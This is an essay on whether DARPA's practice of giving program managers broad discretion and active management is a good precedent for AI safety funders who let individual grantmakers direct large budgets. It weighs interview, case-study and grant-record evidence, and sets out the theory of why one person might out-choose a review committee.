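# DARPA program managers as a precedent for individual AI safety grantmakers

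## The DARPA program manager and the question for AI safety funding

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US Department of Defense agency that funds speculative technology research. Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy created it on February 7, 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It first worked on space technology, missile defense and solid rocket propellants, according to its financial report (DARPA, 2024). NASA soon took over the space work, and DARPA turned to risky military technology that private companies were not backing. It has since funded research behind the internet, stealth aircraft and the Global Positioning System, as well as many projects that failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), a briefing for US lawmakers, notes that other parts of the government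 have tried to copy it.

According to DARPA, Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has asked for $5.039 billion for 2027. Its 2024 financial report lists only about 250 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who design and run the research. In 2016, DARPA said they ran roughly 250 programs at any one time. The 2024 figure is about 300 "research and development projects," which may reflect growth or a different way of counting. Dividing the 2026 budget by 100 gives about $43 million a year for each program manager, a crude average that will be useful for comparison.

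DARPA runs no laboratories and pays outside organizations, known as performers, to do its research. According to the Congressional Research Service, 62% of the money in fiscal year 2020 went to industry, 18% to universities, and 11% to the government's own laboratories and similar bodies. Nonprofits, federally sponsored research centers and foreign groups shared the rest. Zoldi reports in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, instead described three roughly equal shares in a May 2026 talk: one for small businesses and companies new to defense work, one for academia, and one for large engineering and classified projects. Either the universities' share has grown a lot since 2020 or he was speaking loosely.

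### What a program manager does

A program is a set of projects, usually lasting three to five years, that DARPA funds to reach one technical goal. One current program, AWARE, aims to develop a stimulant for sleep-deprived soldiers that works only where near-infrared light activates it. The light would target the parts of the brain that handle decisions, and turning it off would let the soldier sleep. This requires a new molecule and a new device, so the program needs chemists and engineers who might never have applied for funding together.

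At DARPA, the program manager decides whether a goal is worth pursuing, breaks it into pieces, finds performers for each piece and judges their progress. Program managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and they typically serve less than five years, as DARPA's *Program Managers* tells applicants. They do not do the research themselves, but they write the technical goals and milestones and can redirect or end a project while it is running, a practice called active management.

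Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, tried to identify what agencies copying DARPA should copy. Their "ARPA model" (ARPA was DARPA's name until 1972) has four parts. The first is a flexible agency, with few layers of management and the ability to hire and sign contracts outside the usual federal rules. The other three are powers of the program managers, who design programs from the bottom up, have discretion over which projects to fund, and actively manage those projects. They quote the defense analyst Richard Van Atta, who called the program manager "the technical champion who conceives and owns the program."

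### Discretion and peer review

The usual alternative is peer review, which selects proposals by combining the opinions of outside experts. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university science, largely uses this method. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2021 that an NSF program manager generally inherits an existing program, must put proposals before a review panel, and chooses mainly by the panel's rankings. A DARPA program manager creates the program and can choose whether to consult peer reviewers. Individual discretion here means one person's power to choose what gets funded, regardless of reviewers' scores.

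Suppose five experts read a proposal for a new kind of sensor. Two think it is the best idea in years, and three think it cannot work. If rankings decide, the proposal's average score puts it in the middle, too low to be funded. A DARPA program manager who finds the two enthusiasts convincing can back it anyway. The program manager can also turn down a proposal that all five experts liked, perhaps because another performer is already trying that approach.

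DARPA's published rules leave room for both choices. DARPA's *Proposer Instructions* (2024) say that the agency will not evaluate proposals against each other, since they do not all answer the same statement of work. It may fund all of them, some, one or none, and it may take only part of a proposal. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a call for ideas issued in August 2026, strongly encourages applicants to talk to program managers about their interests. Applicants must then submit a short summary or abstract before a full proposal. One test at that stage is whether the idea fits what the office is already funding, so a scientifically strong idea can still be rejected.

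Still, program managers have discretion only within a chain of command. A January 2024 instruction requires DARPA to put proposals through a formal Scientific Review Process, in line with federal purchasing regulations (DARPA, 2024). The August 2026 call lists the criteria in order of importance: technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and whether the cost and schedule are realistic. Advice from outside the government is optional, but the director and deputy director must approve every new program. DARPA's example therefore doesn't quite show that one person can safely hand out millions alone.

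Two agencies modeled on DARPA are also relevant here. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) does for energy technology what DARPA does for defense. Congress authorized it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Its program managers are called program directors. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that began work in 2023, and its Programme Directors have a similar job.

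### The funders in AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Donors gave it around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In 2025 a single foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave more than $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Much more may be coming. The guide cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give away $37–100 billion a year, across all causes, once the two companies go public.

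Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there. These ties are a reason for some caution about the guide's praise of grantmaking as a job, but less so about its dollar totals.

According to the guide, several funders are short of people to choose where this money goes. Most of the choosing is done by program officers, foundation employees who investigate possible grants and recommend them. Some funders also use regrantors, people outside the staff who receive a budget and grant it at their own judgment. ARIA also funds AI safety work, and its Programme Directors have the position closest to a DARPA program manager's.

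The sums per person are already comparable. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. DARPA's crude average of $43 million per program manager falls within that range. A junior grantmaker at a smaller funder would handle far less, perhaps a few million dollars. Program officers at Coefficient Giving, like program managers at DARPA, usually need a senior colleague's approval.

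Many people in this field favor hits-based giving, philanthropy that accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few very large successes. Venture capitalists reason the same way about startups, and 80,000 Hours compares grantmakers to venture capitalists at length. DARPA's leadership holds a similar view of research. In the 2024 financial report, DARPA explains that it does not aim for every project to end up in use, because a 100% success rate would indicate that it was not taking risks.

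The DARPA precedent appeals to AI safety funders because money is arriving faster than committees can spend it, few people know the subject, and people in the field believe the best grants may look odd to most reviewers. DARPA has operated for decades by giving broad authority to each of a small pool of experts. If that is why it succeeded, AI safety funders have a good reason to trust individuals with large budgets and keep outside review light.

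However, the comparison is not yet common in the field's career advice. The 80,000 Hours guide mentions DARPA once, as an example of a useful place to have worked, alongside the National Institutes of Health, which relies heavily on peer review.

### Two questions and the evidence for them

The argument from DARPA depends on two claims. The first is that individual discretion produced DARPA's results. Program managers did have discretion, but the agency had other advantages too. It has spent billions of dollars a year for decades, and Congress exempted it from many of the rules that slow down federal hiring and contracting. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts also credit its ties to the Pentagon's leadership, its long-running support for the same families of technology, and its role as a first customer for new inventions. A committee with the same advantages might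 have done well, or it might have done much worse. We can't tell which from DARPA's list of inventions, because there was no committee-run version to compare it with.

The results are hard to measure. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the returns to innovation are extremely uneven, so one success can make up for many failures. If an agency is looking for one-in-a-thousand ideas, a few years of patents and publications are little evidence of whether it is finding them. One would expect a run of bad years from such an agency whether it was run well or badly.

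The second question is whether AI safety funders share the conditions under which discretion worked at DARPA, if it did. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission, on early-stage technologies whose performance could still improve a great deal, in a field where the existing system of companies and funders leaves good ideas undeveloped. Parts of AI safety may fit that description. But a grantmaker in the field may also fund a think tank, a fellowship or one person's career change, and it is not obvious what a technical milestone would be for any of these.

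DARPA program managers and AI safety grantmakers also have different tools. A DARPA program manager sets milestones before the work starts and can move the money elsewhere if a project misses them. An AI safety grantmaker can attach conditions to a grant but may also give money with no restrictions. According to 80,000 Hours, the grantmaker might then talk to the grantee every other week or once a year. If DARPA's results owe more to what program managers do after choosing a project than to how they choose it, a foundation that copies only their way of choosing is copying the less important part.

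Several kinds of evidence of varying strength bear on these questions. Insiders' accounts and interviews are the most plentiful. Former program managers and directors know how decisions were made, which no outsider can reconstruct from published rules, but they have reputations to protect and saw only the system they worked in. DARPA's public introduction to the agency credits its success to its program managers and its unusual ways of funding research. This claim is informative, but DARPA would also have reason to make it to attract recruits.

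Theory can explain why, under certain assumptions, one informed person might choose better than a panel, but it doesn't show that those assumptions hold at any real agency. Case histories follow a single program from the first idea to the outcome, so they can show whether a particular person's decision mattered. However, they are a biased sample, because historians seldom write books about programs that ended without notable results.

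Grant records avoid that problem because they include the failures. With enough of them, a researcher can check whether the projects that program staff picked against the reviewers' advice did better or worse than the rest. But DARPA has mostly kept its files closed. In 2018 Azoulay and colleagues knew of only two academics, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who had ever received access to the agency's internal archives. The one quantitative study they could find that used internal data from any agency of this type concerned ARPA-E, which had not yet had a success on the scale of the internet. They knew ARPA-E well, since two of the four sat on the National Academies committee that assessed it and the other two were consultants to the committee. The best statistics therefore come from ARPA-E, whose record is still in dispute, rather than from DARPA, which had the famous successes.

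The last kind of evidence is the experience of AI safety funders that already rely on individual judgment. It is the most direct because it does not depend on an analogy with defense research. But the record is short, since most of the money has gone out in the past few years, and 80,000 Hours concedes that grants in this field are often hard to judge.

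## How a program manager gets, uses and loses authority

Three former program managers have described the job in enough detail to follow it from hiring to departure. Larry Jackel, in *Program Management at DARPA*, describes programs he started in the 2000s to bring machine learning into robotics. Jinendra Ranka, in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, covers his work in the agency's Strategic Technology Office from 2008 to 2013. Joshua Elliott, who ran AI programs from 2017 to 2023, discusses his work in a Statecraft interview, *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*. All three had a great deal of freedom once a program was running, but they needed several other people to agree before it could start.

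DARPA has a director, a deputy director and about half a dozen technical offices, each with its own director. Program managers report to the office directors.

### Getting hired

Elliott was about to take a year's leave from the University of Chicago to run a startup when a DARPA program manager, whom he had met once, called to offer him an interview. He first thought the caller had the wrong Joshua Elliott. His doctorate was in theoretical particle physics, and he had never taken a computer science class. Ranka, a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had little management experience and had never worked on a DARPA program. Jackel knew the machine learning groups at Bell Laboratories but had no direct experience of robotics, the field he would be funding.

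DARPA can hire program managers quickly because it recruits outside the civil service's hiring rules and pay scales, as Piore, Colatat and Reynolds (2015) explain in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*. It can pay better than other agencies, though not quite as well as industry. In *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*, Windham (2019) writes that DARPA's leaders ask colleagues to suggest candidates, and that departing managers sometimes recommend their own replacements. Professors can usually take leave from their universities, while people from companies generally have to resign.

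Elliott says the biggest part of the interview is a practice pitch for a program. He thinks that nine times out of ten the new manager ends up running a modified version of it, or something else altogether. The office director and the agency director can each reject a candidate. Tony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2009, made every hiring decision himself. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, a set of nine case studies by Cheney and Van Atta, reports that he often sent candidates away with homework and met them again before deciding. Ranka had one interview with the director and started work three weeks later.

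A lot depends on these hiring choices, and the people who make them admit to a good deal of guesswork. In DARPA's published account of its culture (DARPA, 2016), Stefanie Tompkins, who then ran the Defense Sciences Office, estimated that 30% of new hires turn out to be "amazing" and said nobody can know in advance which 30%. If DARPA's recruiters can't identify the best people in advance, AI safety funders probably can't either. DARPA protects itself with short contracts. Ranka says the first one lasts two years, and the agency can decline to renew it.

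### From an idea to an approved program

Hiring a manager does not commit DARPA to the manager's idea. Ranka says approval for a program can take from a few weeks to a few years. In the meantime, a new manager often looks after someone else's work. Jackel took over two programs that were ending, one on autonomous navigation and one on vehicle mobility. He spent his first six months watching field tests and asking questions, worked out what was limiting the robots' performance, and proposed three new programs.

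Piore and colleagues found that this exploratory period often lasts a year or more. Managers read, visit laboratories and call researchers together to argue about what might be possible. One manager described such a meeting to Fuchs for *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010). In the mid-1990s he was discussing carbon nanotubes with a colleague when he thought to call a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. The chemist arrived within two days, and another scientist came from Harvard. None of the scientists had published or patented together before.

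A manager can also pay for a "seedling," a small, quick project to test whether an idea is plausible. Ranka says a good seedling moves an idea "from disbelief to doubt." The manager can start a program while the idea is still in doubt, provided they can describe at least one way it might work.

To win approval, the manager has to answer a list of questions known as the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, who was director from 1975 to 1977. According to Fuchs, his own list had six questions. The version that Ranka gives has eight:

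1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where do their methods fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why might it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it is working?

Public descriptions of Jackel's best-documented program, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), show what the answers can look like. LAGR was meant to produce robots that could cross rough country on their own. Most robot vehicles at the time mapped the ground just ahead with cameras and laser range finders, and their software could spot only specific obstacles, such as rocks and ditches. An unexpected fence could defeat them, according to *Darpas robo race fix cars that think* (2004), a news report on the launch. LAGR would instead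 let the robots learn. The program would take three years, with monthly races as its exams. In *Learning Navigation and Locomotion for Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, a talk to researchers that year, Jackel pointed to an earlier DARPA program that had set out to establish how well robots could already navigate, which gave him a ready answer to the second question.

Managers present their answers first to their own office and then to the Tech Council, an agency-wide meeting. Two of them told DARPA that they had spent months revising their presentations. Many listeners are not experts in the field, so managers have to persuade people who can't check every detail. The director and deputy director then make the decision. DARPA says it leaves the decision to them because committees sometimes vote for the lowest common denominator.

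In Jackel's case, the heads of two offices coached him on his proposals and Tether decided. Windham counts two levels of approval, the office and the agency. Benjamin Reinhardt, in an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?*, counts only one official checkpoint. They may differ only on whether an office head who helps with the pitch also counts as a level of approval. Either way, the director makes the final decision at this stage.

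Managers also have a veto, though. John Launchbury, who then headed the Information Innovation Office, told DARPA that nothing happens unless a program manager is passionate about it. If no capable person wants to run a program, the office doesn't run it. This probably varies by office, since Cheney and Van Atta found cases where DARPA hired managers to run programs their superiors had thought up.

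### Choosing who does the work

After approval, the manager writes a Broad Agency Announcement, the public call for proposals. Ranka says this takes about a month, including getting permission to release it. Applicants then have 45 to 60 days to respond, and the manager may hold a workshop for them to ask questions and form teams.

Jackel had perhaps a hundred proposals to read. Calls typically drew five to ten times as many as DARPA could fund, and he found the wasted effort painful. Ranka estimates that a good proposal takes several people about a month. If "several" means three, a hundred proposals take 25 person-years, most of it spent on proposals that DARPA doesn't fund. The short summaries that DARPA now asks for first save some of this work.

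The three accounts of how proposals are selected differ somewhat. Piore and colleagues write that the manager consults experts but that the final choice "rests with the PM alone." Elliott says he chose the proposals he wanted and took them to a meeting where his office's leaders signed off. Jackel appointed a handful of government employees, and together they reviewed and ranked the proposals. He took the list to the director's office, where the director told him how far down the list the money would go.

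Jackel's procedure resembles peer review at the NSF, where staff also generally work down a ranked list, but the two differ in who controls the ranking. Jackel picked the reviewers, led their discussion, and had designed the program whose goals the proposals had to meet, whereas an NSF panel consists of outside researchers from the applicant's discipline. Neither Jackel nor Elliott mentions a case in which the leadership overturned a selection, so it is unclear whether the sign-off was a real check or a formality.

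A DARPA award is usually a contract with specific deliverables, whereas an NSF award is a grant that carries few obligations. DARPA's contracting staff have to keep each deal within federal law, but they have more flexibility than most. Since 1989, Congress has let the agency write "Other Transactions," agreements that can be exempt from most purchasing rules. These help attract small companies that can't afford the paperwork of an ordinary defense contract.

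Ranka says the whole process takes about six months, from the director's approval to the first day of technical work. But his figures for the separate steps, including two months for evaluation and three for contracting, add up to nearly eight. Even eight months is fast for a government agency, and the speed matters to a manager who may have only four years in the job.

### Running a program and ending it

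Ranka compares the program manager at this stage to a chief executive, and the office and agency directors to a board. Jackel reported to them about once a year on each program and largely had "full autonomy" in between. Gill Pratt, a later robotics manager whom Jackel advised, had about $50 million a year for six years, slightly more than today's average of roughly $43 million per manager.

LAGR shows what a manager can do with this freedom. *Locomotion and Navigation* (Jackel, Hackett et al., 2007) explains that DARPA gave every team the same hardware so that they could concentrate on how the robot behaved. The eight teams had three months to get used to the machine before the monthly tests began. According to Scientific American, most self-navigating robots before LAGR could plan a route only about 25 feet ahead, which Jackel likened to driving in dense fog, so the managers set tests that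 challenged the new robots' depth perception. Jackel drew on his training as an experimental physicist to help plan field tests, and he suggested ways for the teams to use machine learning.

Halfway through, the program changed from a contest into a more cooperative effort. According to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, LAGR had two 18-month phases and 27 tests in all. In the second phase, DARPA suggested that every team hand over its best algorithms, and NIST built a framework for running them together on one vehicle. This would have been much harder to arrange for a funder that had made eight separate grants and had no say over what happened next.

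Elliott managed even more intensively. He describes meetings every six months, sometimes with 200 people, five working-group calls a week, and day-long visits to research teams. He had eight programs to manage and fourteen technologies to hand over to users, and he says things start "falling through the cracks" under that load, even with a good support team. An AI safety grantmaker with a $100 million portfolio and no support staff could not work this way for long.

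His best example of changing course came when large language models arrived. Over four years he had put $10–12 million into an older kind of language software, meant to help analysts find causes and effects in large amounts of text. He replaced most of it with a fine-tuned model, which worked as well on the first try and sometimes better. He counts this as a technical failure because he had not seen the change coming. It's also a good argument for letting someone redirect money mid-project, since a grantee with a fixed four-year plan might have finished building the obsolete version.

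Elliott doesn't say whether he had to ask permission. That may have depended on the director. Windham reports that some directors paid little attention to the original milestones when judging a project, while others required managers to get formal approval before changing them.

Milestones are also the main way to stop work. Piore and colleagues found that DARPA often deliberately set unrealistically high targets to provoke discussion of the obstacles. As a side effect, almost any project could fall short of its contract, which gave DARPA grounds to cut it off. MIT researchers disliked this more than anything else about the agency. A doctoral student could lose funding in the middle of a thesis because a rival approach had done better or, under Tether, because the agency's budget had shrunk. Several professors told interviewers they now avoided depending on any one funder.

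It is less clear how often DARPA uses this power. Ranka writes that directors "will not hesitate to terminate" a program that misses its targets, and that only 5 to 10 programs in 100 meet their goals and pass into use. Reinhardt gives a similar success rate and adds that only 10% of projects end early. Neither explains where the numbers come from, and Reinhardt's 10% is for projects, which are only parts of programs. But if the figures are roughly right, most programs that miss their goals still run to their scheduled end.

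Piore and colleagues say that DARPA tends to redefine a struggling project rather than cancel it, and they were told that this is why it won't estimate a success rate. DARPA does cancel some projects. At the end of 2015, it stopped developing a small rocket for launching satellites from an aircraft after tests showed that the rocket's fuel was dangerously volatile.

Managers can keep their standing after a program fails. Chris Schulz ran a program to build a glider that would fly at 20 times the speed of sound. Both test flights ended after about nine minutes, and the first was supposed to last 30. DARPA still named him its Program Manager of the Year for 2011. Ranka says the agency blames managers for a failure only when they misunderstood the problem, chose poor measures of success or ignored the risks. This is a sensible way to encourage ambition, though it leaves the directors to decide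 which failures to excuse.

### Leaving

DARPA prints an expiration date on each manager's badge, partly to create a sense of urgency. Ranka stayed five years and Elliott about six. Cheney and Van Atta found that some managers stay longer than the standard term or return for further stints over several decades.

The departing manager's programs usually pass to a successor, who can change or cut them. Jackel inherited programs from a predecessor who warned him that people seeking funding would treat him like a king, and advised him not to act like one. Jackel found that he suddenly had many new friends and that nobody contradicted him.

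The people who stay are mostly contractors. Piore and colleagues found that consulting firms supply DARPA with everything from clerical help to scientific advice, and that their staff train new managers and advise them throughout their terms. Some of these consultants had been program managers themselves. Piore and colleagues conclude that much of DARPA's flexibility is "illusory." That may be too strong, since a consultant can't approve a program or choose which teams carry it out. Still, DARPA has not tried short terms without permanent advisers, so an organization that did would be departing from its model.

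### How the manager's freedom has changed

Little of this procedure existed in the 1960s. Jack Ruina, who became director in 1961, delegated control to office directors and program managers, and encouraged them to accept unsolicited proposals and award contracts without competition. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam 2025) draws on a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman to describe how this worked in the agency's computing office. A manager might call a researcher and ask if he was interested in a project. If they agreed, the proposal was effectively approved before it arrived, and money could follow within days or weeks.

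However, the ideas in that office often came from its directors, such as J. C. R. Licklider. Many of the program managers under them carried out someone else's plan, with a lot of freedom over how to do it. So the period that people remember as DARPA's freest is a weaker precedent for trusting each junior grantmaker's vision than it first appears. It may be a better precedent for trusting a few exceptional people a level above them.

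The first big tightening of control over program managers came in the 1970s, when the Vietnam War had made Congress suspicious of defense research without a clear military use. Heilmeier thought the agency had drifted too far into basic science and called it "NSF West." He gave every funding order what he called a "wire brushing" to make sure it had concrete deliverables and milestones. His questions were reasonable, and managers already asked themselves similar ones, but now a proposal had to answer all of them thoroughly to get money.

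The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 changed the job more. It required far more of DARPA's contracts to go through formal competition and limited contact between government buyers and potential bidders. The limit on contact was awkward for managers who had always planned their programs by talking to the researchers they meant to hire. Stephen Squires, at DARPA, devised a looser call for proposals that legally allowed some of these conversations, and it developed into today's Broad Agency Announcement. Even so, funding that had once taken days or weeks increasingly took months.

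Paul Losleben, a program manager at the time, complained that he had twice his old budget and was "accomplishing less." Ronald Ohlander, whose budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million, thought the extra money was worth more than the lost freedom. Many of the harshest complaints that Gilliam quotes come from people who had done well under the old system. Computer scientists at universities which that system did not favor had complained about it too.

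The rules have loosened at some times and tightened at others. Heilmeier's successor restored some of the basic research money, and the 1989 contracting powers made it easier to work with companies. In the 2000s, Tether tied funding to "go/no-go" reviews, typically every six to nine months, at which a project had to reach a set technical result or stop. The share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half. For many programs, Tether also wanted one of the armed services to promise in advance to take over the funding if the research succeeded.

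Jackel, who ran his robotics programs under Tether, reports nearly full autonomy between annual reviews. Tether seems to have tightly controlled which people and programs DARPA took on and which contracts continued, while leaving managers fairly free to run their programs day to day. Elliott, who doesn't single out any director, thinks rules build up at DARPA like "scar tissue" until someone removes them, which can take decades.

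Program managers' freedom has also varied between offices. Cheney and Van Atta found that managers were more likely to originate programs in the offices closest to basic science, while directors and Pentagon officials more often drove the large weapons projects. They suggest that imitators may do better to copy the agency's flexibility than any single version of its process. That would mean letting the director and office directors choose how to start programs. It also matters for AI safety funders that the version with the least outside review dates from about fifty years ago.

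### What interviews can and can't establish

Former managers' accounts are weak evidence on whether their discretion produced better research. DARPA selected them, and every manager Piore and colleagues interviewed remembered the job as a high point of their career. Jackel went on to consult for DARPA, and Elliott helps run a training scheme for people who want to lead similar programs. Candidates the directors turned away have left no comparable accounts.

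DARPA's own account contains a good example of the problem. An engineer claimed he could make military vehicles five times more likely to survive a roadside bomb. DARPA's experts said that doubling survivability was probably the limit and advised against funding him. DARPA funded him anyway, and survivability improved tenfold. The story shows that overruling experts can pay off, but it would be more persuasive alongside a count of the times DARPA overruled experts who turned out to be right.

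Fuchs's study was broader. Between 2006 and 2008 she did more than fifty interviews about four technologies for making faster computer chips, all of which DARPA's microelectronics office had supported at some point since 1992. She talked to managers, office directors, professors, startup founders and employees of the big chip companies, and checked what they told her against patents, publications and DARPA's public records.

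Fuchs heard conflicting accounts of where ideas came from. A former office director credited the manager's passion and vision, while researchers said the ideas were theirs and the manager had found the money. Fuchs argues that managers hear from everyone, because everyone wants funding, and can therefore notice when several people are pursuing the same idea. In *ARPA*, a later set of slides, she calls the manager "the central node to which ideas flow."

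One manager told her how this had worked with silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. A researcher at UCLA showed him a graph with two data points that suggested a useful effect. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager replied, and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. He gave the researcher a little money, then called a scientist at IBM who was studying the same effect and gave him about $2 million. DARPA then required the people it funded to present their work to one another at workshops. They might otherwise have kept their early results to themselves.

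Managers could also fund competing approaches instead of guessing which would win. The same manager paid IBM and an MIT laboratory to pursue competing versions of another chip technology. Fuchs found that managers still worked in much the same way under Tether, though they now brought together teams led by established companies more often than individual star scientists. IBM and Intel took DARPA's interest in a technology as a reason to spend their own money on it.

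Her evidence is limited to one office. Two of her four technologies had already reached mainstream production, so she was partly asking people to explain a success. She found many of her interviewees through other interviewees, which is a good way to map a network but may miss the people it left out.

Piore and colleagues wanted to compare DARPA with the NSF, which paid for their study. DARPA refused to give them data or names, so they studied their own university, MIT. They interviewed 22 faculty members and 12 current or former agency officials, and collected records of all the outside research funding MIT received from 1997 to 2008. The professors all said that working with DARPA was intellectually exciting and that dealing with the NSF was dull. Piore and colleagues point out that nearly all of these professors had taken DARPA's money. The professors preferred the NSF for its security,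 since a grant, once awarded, would last.

The interviews also made the two agencies look less different than their reputations suggest. NSF program managers can fund a proposal out of the panel's order if a supervisor agrees, and their training covers how to do it. The professors had not realized that program managers had this much discretion. One who had served on NSF panels insisted that he and his colleagues could pick risky, original research if the agency asked them to. If he is right, the NSF's caution comes from its instructions to reviewers, and a funder could get bolder choices without giving up peer review.

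The funding records allow a rough comparison of results:

| MIT awards, 1997–2008 | DARPA | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards | 519 | 2,988 |
| Average award | $2.1 million | $0.56 million |
| Awards leading to a patent | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Funding per patent | $7.1 million | $6.5 million |
| Funding per associated startup | $54.5 million | $83.6 million |

Piore and colleagues conclude that DARPA did better than any other agency on patents, licenses and new businesses. A DARPA award was about four times as likely as an NSF award to lead to a patent, but it was also nearly four times as large, and the NSF produced slightly more patents per dollar. DARPA produced more startups per dollar, since each agency had 20 and DARPA's total budget was smaller. That could reflect its managers' skill, or that DARPA pays for work closer to practical use.

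Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, used MIT's records to test a narrower claim, that DARPA's managers bring together people who would not otherwise have collaborated. He interviewed 39 DARPA-funded scientists and program managers, then compared DARPA-funded inventions with similar ones that DARPA didn't fund. The DARPA inventions were at least 6 percentage points more likely to involve a new collaboration. This comparison can't rule out that DARPA picks more sociable scientists, and a new partnership may not produce a better invention. But the result fits what Fuchs heard about workshops, and it concerns what managers do after they choose whom to fund. An AI safety funder could try this by having its grantees present unfinished work to one another, without giving anyone sole power over the grants.

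## Why one person's judgment might beat a committee's, in theory

Azoulay and colleagues would probably warn a funder against copying only DARPA's workshops. They suggest that the four elements of the ARPA model are complements, meaning each one benefits an organization more if it also has the others.

### Four practices that may need one another

A flexible organization mainly saves time. ARPA-E's program directors all report to one deputy director, and DARPA, with roughly ten times the budget, has only one more layer of management.

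Bottom-up program design gives each program a definite aim. A program director at ARPA-E may spend 18 months of a three-year contract turning an idea into a program, so most create only one. That program might give ten teams $3 million each. In 2010 ARPA-E asked for new ways to store electricity for the grid, and would fund only those that might eventually cost $100 per kilowatt-hour. The industry later adopted that figure as its benchmark.

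A target like this gives a program director a reason to depart from reviewers' scores. If the two best-reviewed proposals are versions of the same battery, they might fail for the same reason, so the director can fund one of them along with a lower-scoring proposal for a different kind of battery. Reviewers who score each proposal separately can't make that choice.

Active management then limits the cost of bad guesses. Suppose ten projects would each cost $1 million a year for three years, and after one year the manager can tell that nine are hopeless. Letting all ten finish costs $30 million. Stopping the nine cuts the total to $12 million, so the same budget could pay for two and a half times as many attempts. Economists call the right to stop, expand or redirect a project a "real option," which is worth more when the outcome is more uncertain.

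This control limits researchers' freedom. Azoulay found in earlier work that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who can change direction whenever they like, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants fixed their aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in the ARPA model the program manager does the exploring. But this makes the manager's talent matter much more, a problem they call "the dark side of discretion." A poor manager with these powers might do more harm than a poor review panel, because good researchers would have less freedom to work around the mistakes.

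Azoulay and colleagues offer the bundle as a proposal and say nobody has tested it. DARPA's early history doesn't fit it well, because in the 1960s the agency mostly relied on picking the right people and did little active management. Yet *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) cites a count by Reinhardt in which more than 70% of the agency's outstanding successes date from before 1972. The count is weak evidence that the old rules were better, since Reinhardt worked from DARPA's own list of achievements and older inventions have had longer to prove their importance. But it does suggest that discretion can work without close management. The National Academies committee that assessed ARPA-E thought empowered staff and active management helped, but that an agency could succeed without them or fail with them.

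But if the bundle theory is right, a foundation that copies only the freedom to choose grants takes on the risks of individual discretion without DARPA's ways of limiting the losses.

### Where the model should work

Azoulay and colleagues also set three conditions for using the model, one of which is a mission with measurable goals. They doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a government program to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, because nobody can measure that understanding. Elliott gave Statecraft the example of HSARPA, the homeland security version of DARPA, which collapsed soon after its creation. People who worked there largely blame the lack of a clear mission. But poor setup may instead be to blame. Bonvillian writes in *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones* that the government never set the agency up properly and that many of its early staff left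 in frustration.

The technology should also be young. Performance often follows an S-shaped curve as research effort accumulates, with slow progress at first, then rapid gains, then very small ones. The ARPA model suits the bottom of the curve, where a technology exists but few people have explored it. Higher up, experts have more results to go on and probably disagree less about what to try next, so a committee loses less by averaging their opinions.

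The last condition is a blocked path from research to use, often called the "valley of death." A new energy technology may need a lot of money before anyone can show that it works at full scale, and then it has to compete immediately with established suppliers. Drug development needs less help getting from research to use. A startup can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a large company that knows how to finish developing the drug.

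AI safety meets these conditions unevenly. A program could aim to detect hidden instructions in 95% of a set of test models, a goal as measurable as the price of a battery. Understanding how neural networks reason is harder to measure, like the BRAIN Initiative's goal. Most AI safety techniques are young. Their path to use can be blocked because a company that adopts an expensive safety method pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Azoulay and colleagues make a similar argument about defense, where companies invest too little because security benefits everyone. But much AI safety money goes to think tanks and training, where the idea of a blocked path from laboratory to market hardly applies.

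### How an average removes disputed ideas

Suppose three reviewers score two proposals from 1 to 5, and the funder can afford only one.

| Proposal | Scores | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4 |
| B | 5, 5, 1 | 1 | 3.67 | 5 |

A wins if the funder ranks proposals by their lowest or mean score, and B wins if it ranks them by their highest. Two of the three reviewers think B is outstanding, and none thinks A is. But those two can each score B only one point above A, while the critic can score it three points below. If the two enthusiasts believe B is worth a hundred times as much as A, they can't express that on the scale.

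*Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 55 of the largest American venture capital firms, and 35 replied. For the youngest startups, 60% of the firms let any one partner commit the firm's money whatever the others thought. Another 30% did so unless a colleague used a veto. For slightly older startups, the share using this "champions" rule fell to 20%, and for mature ones the firms mostly wanted a majority or everyone to agree. *Catching outliers*, a later version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, reports that the firms said they used the rule to catch outliers.

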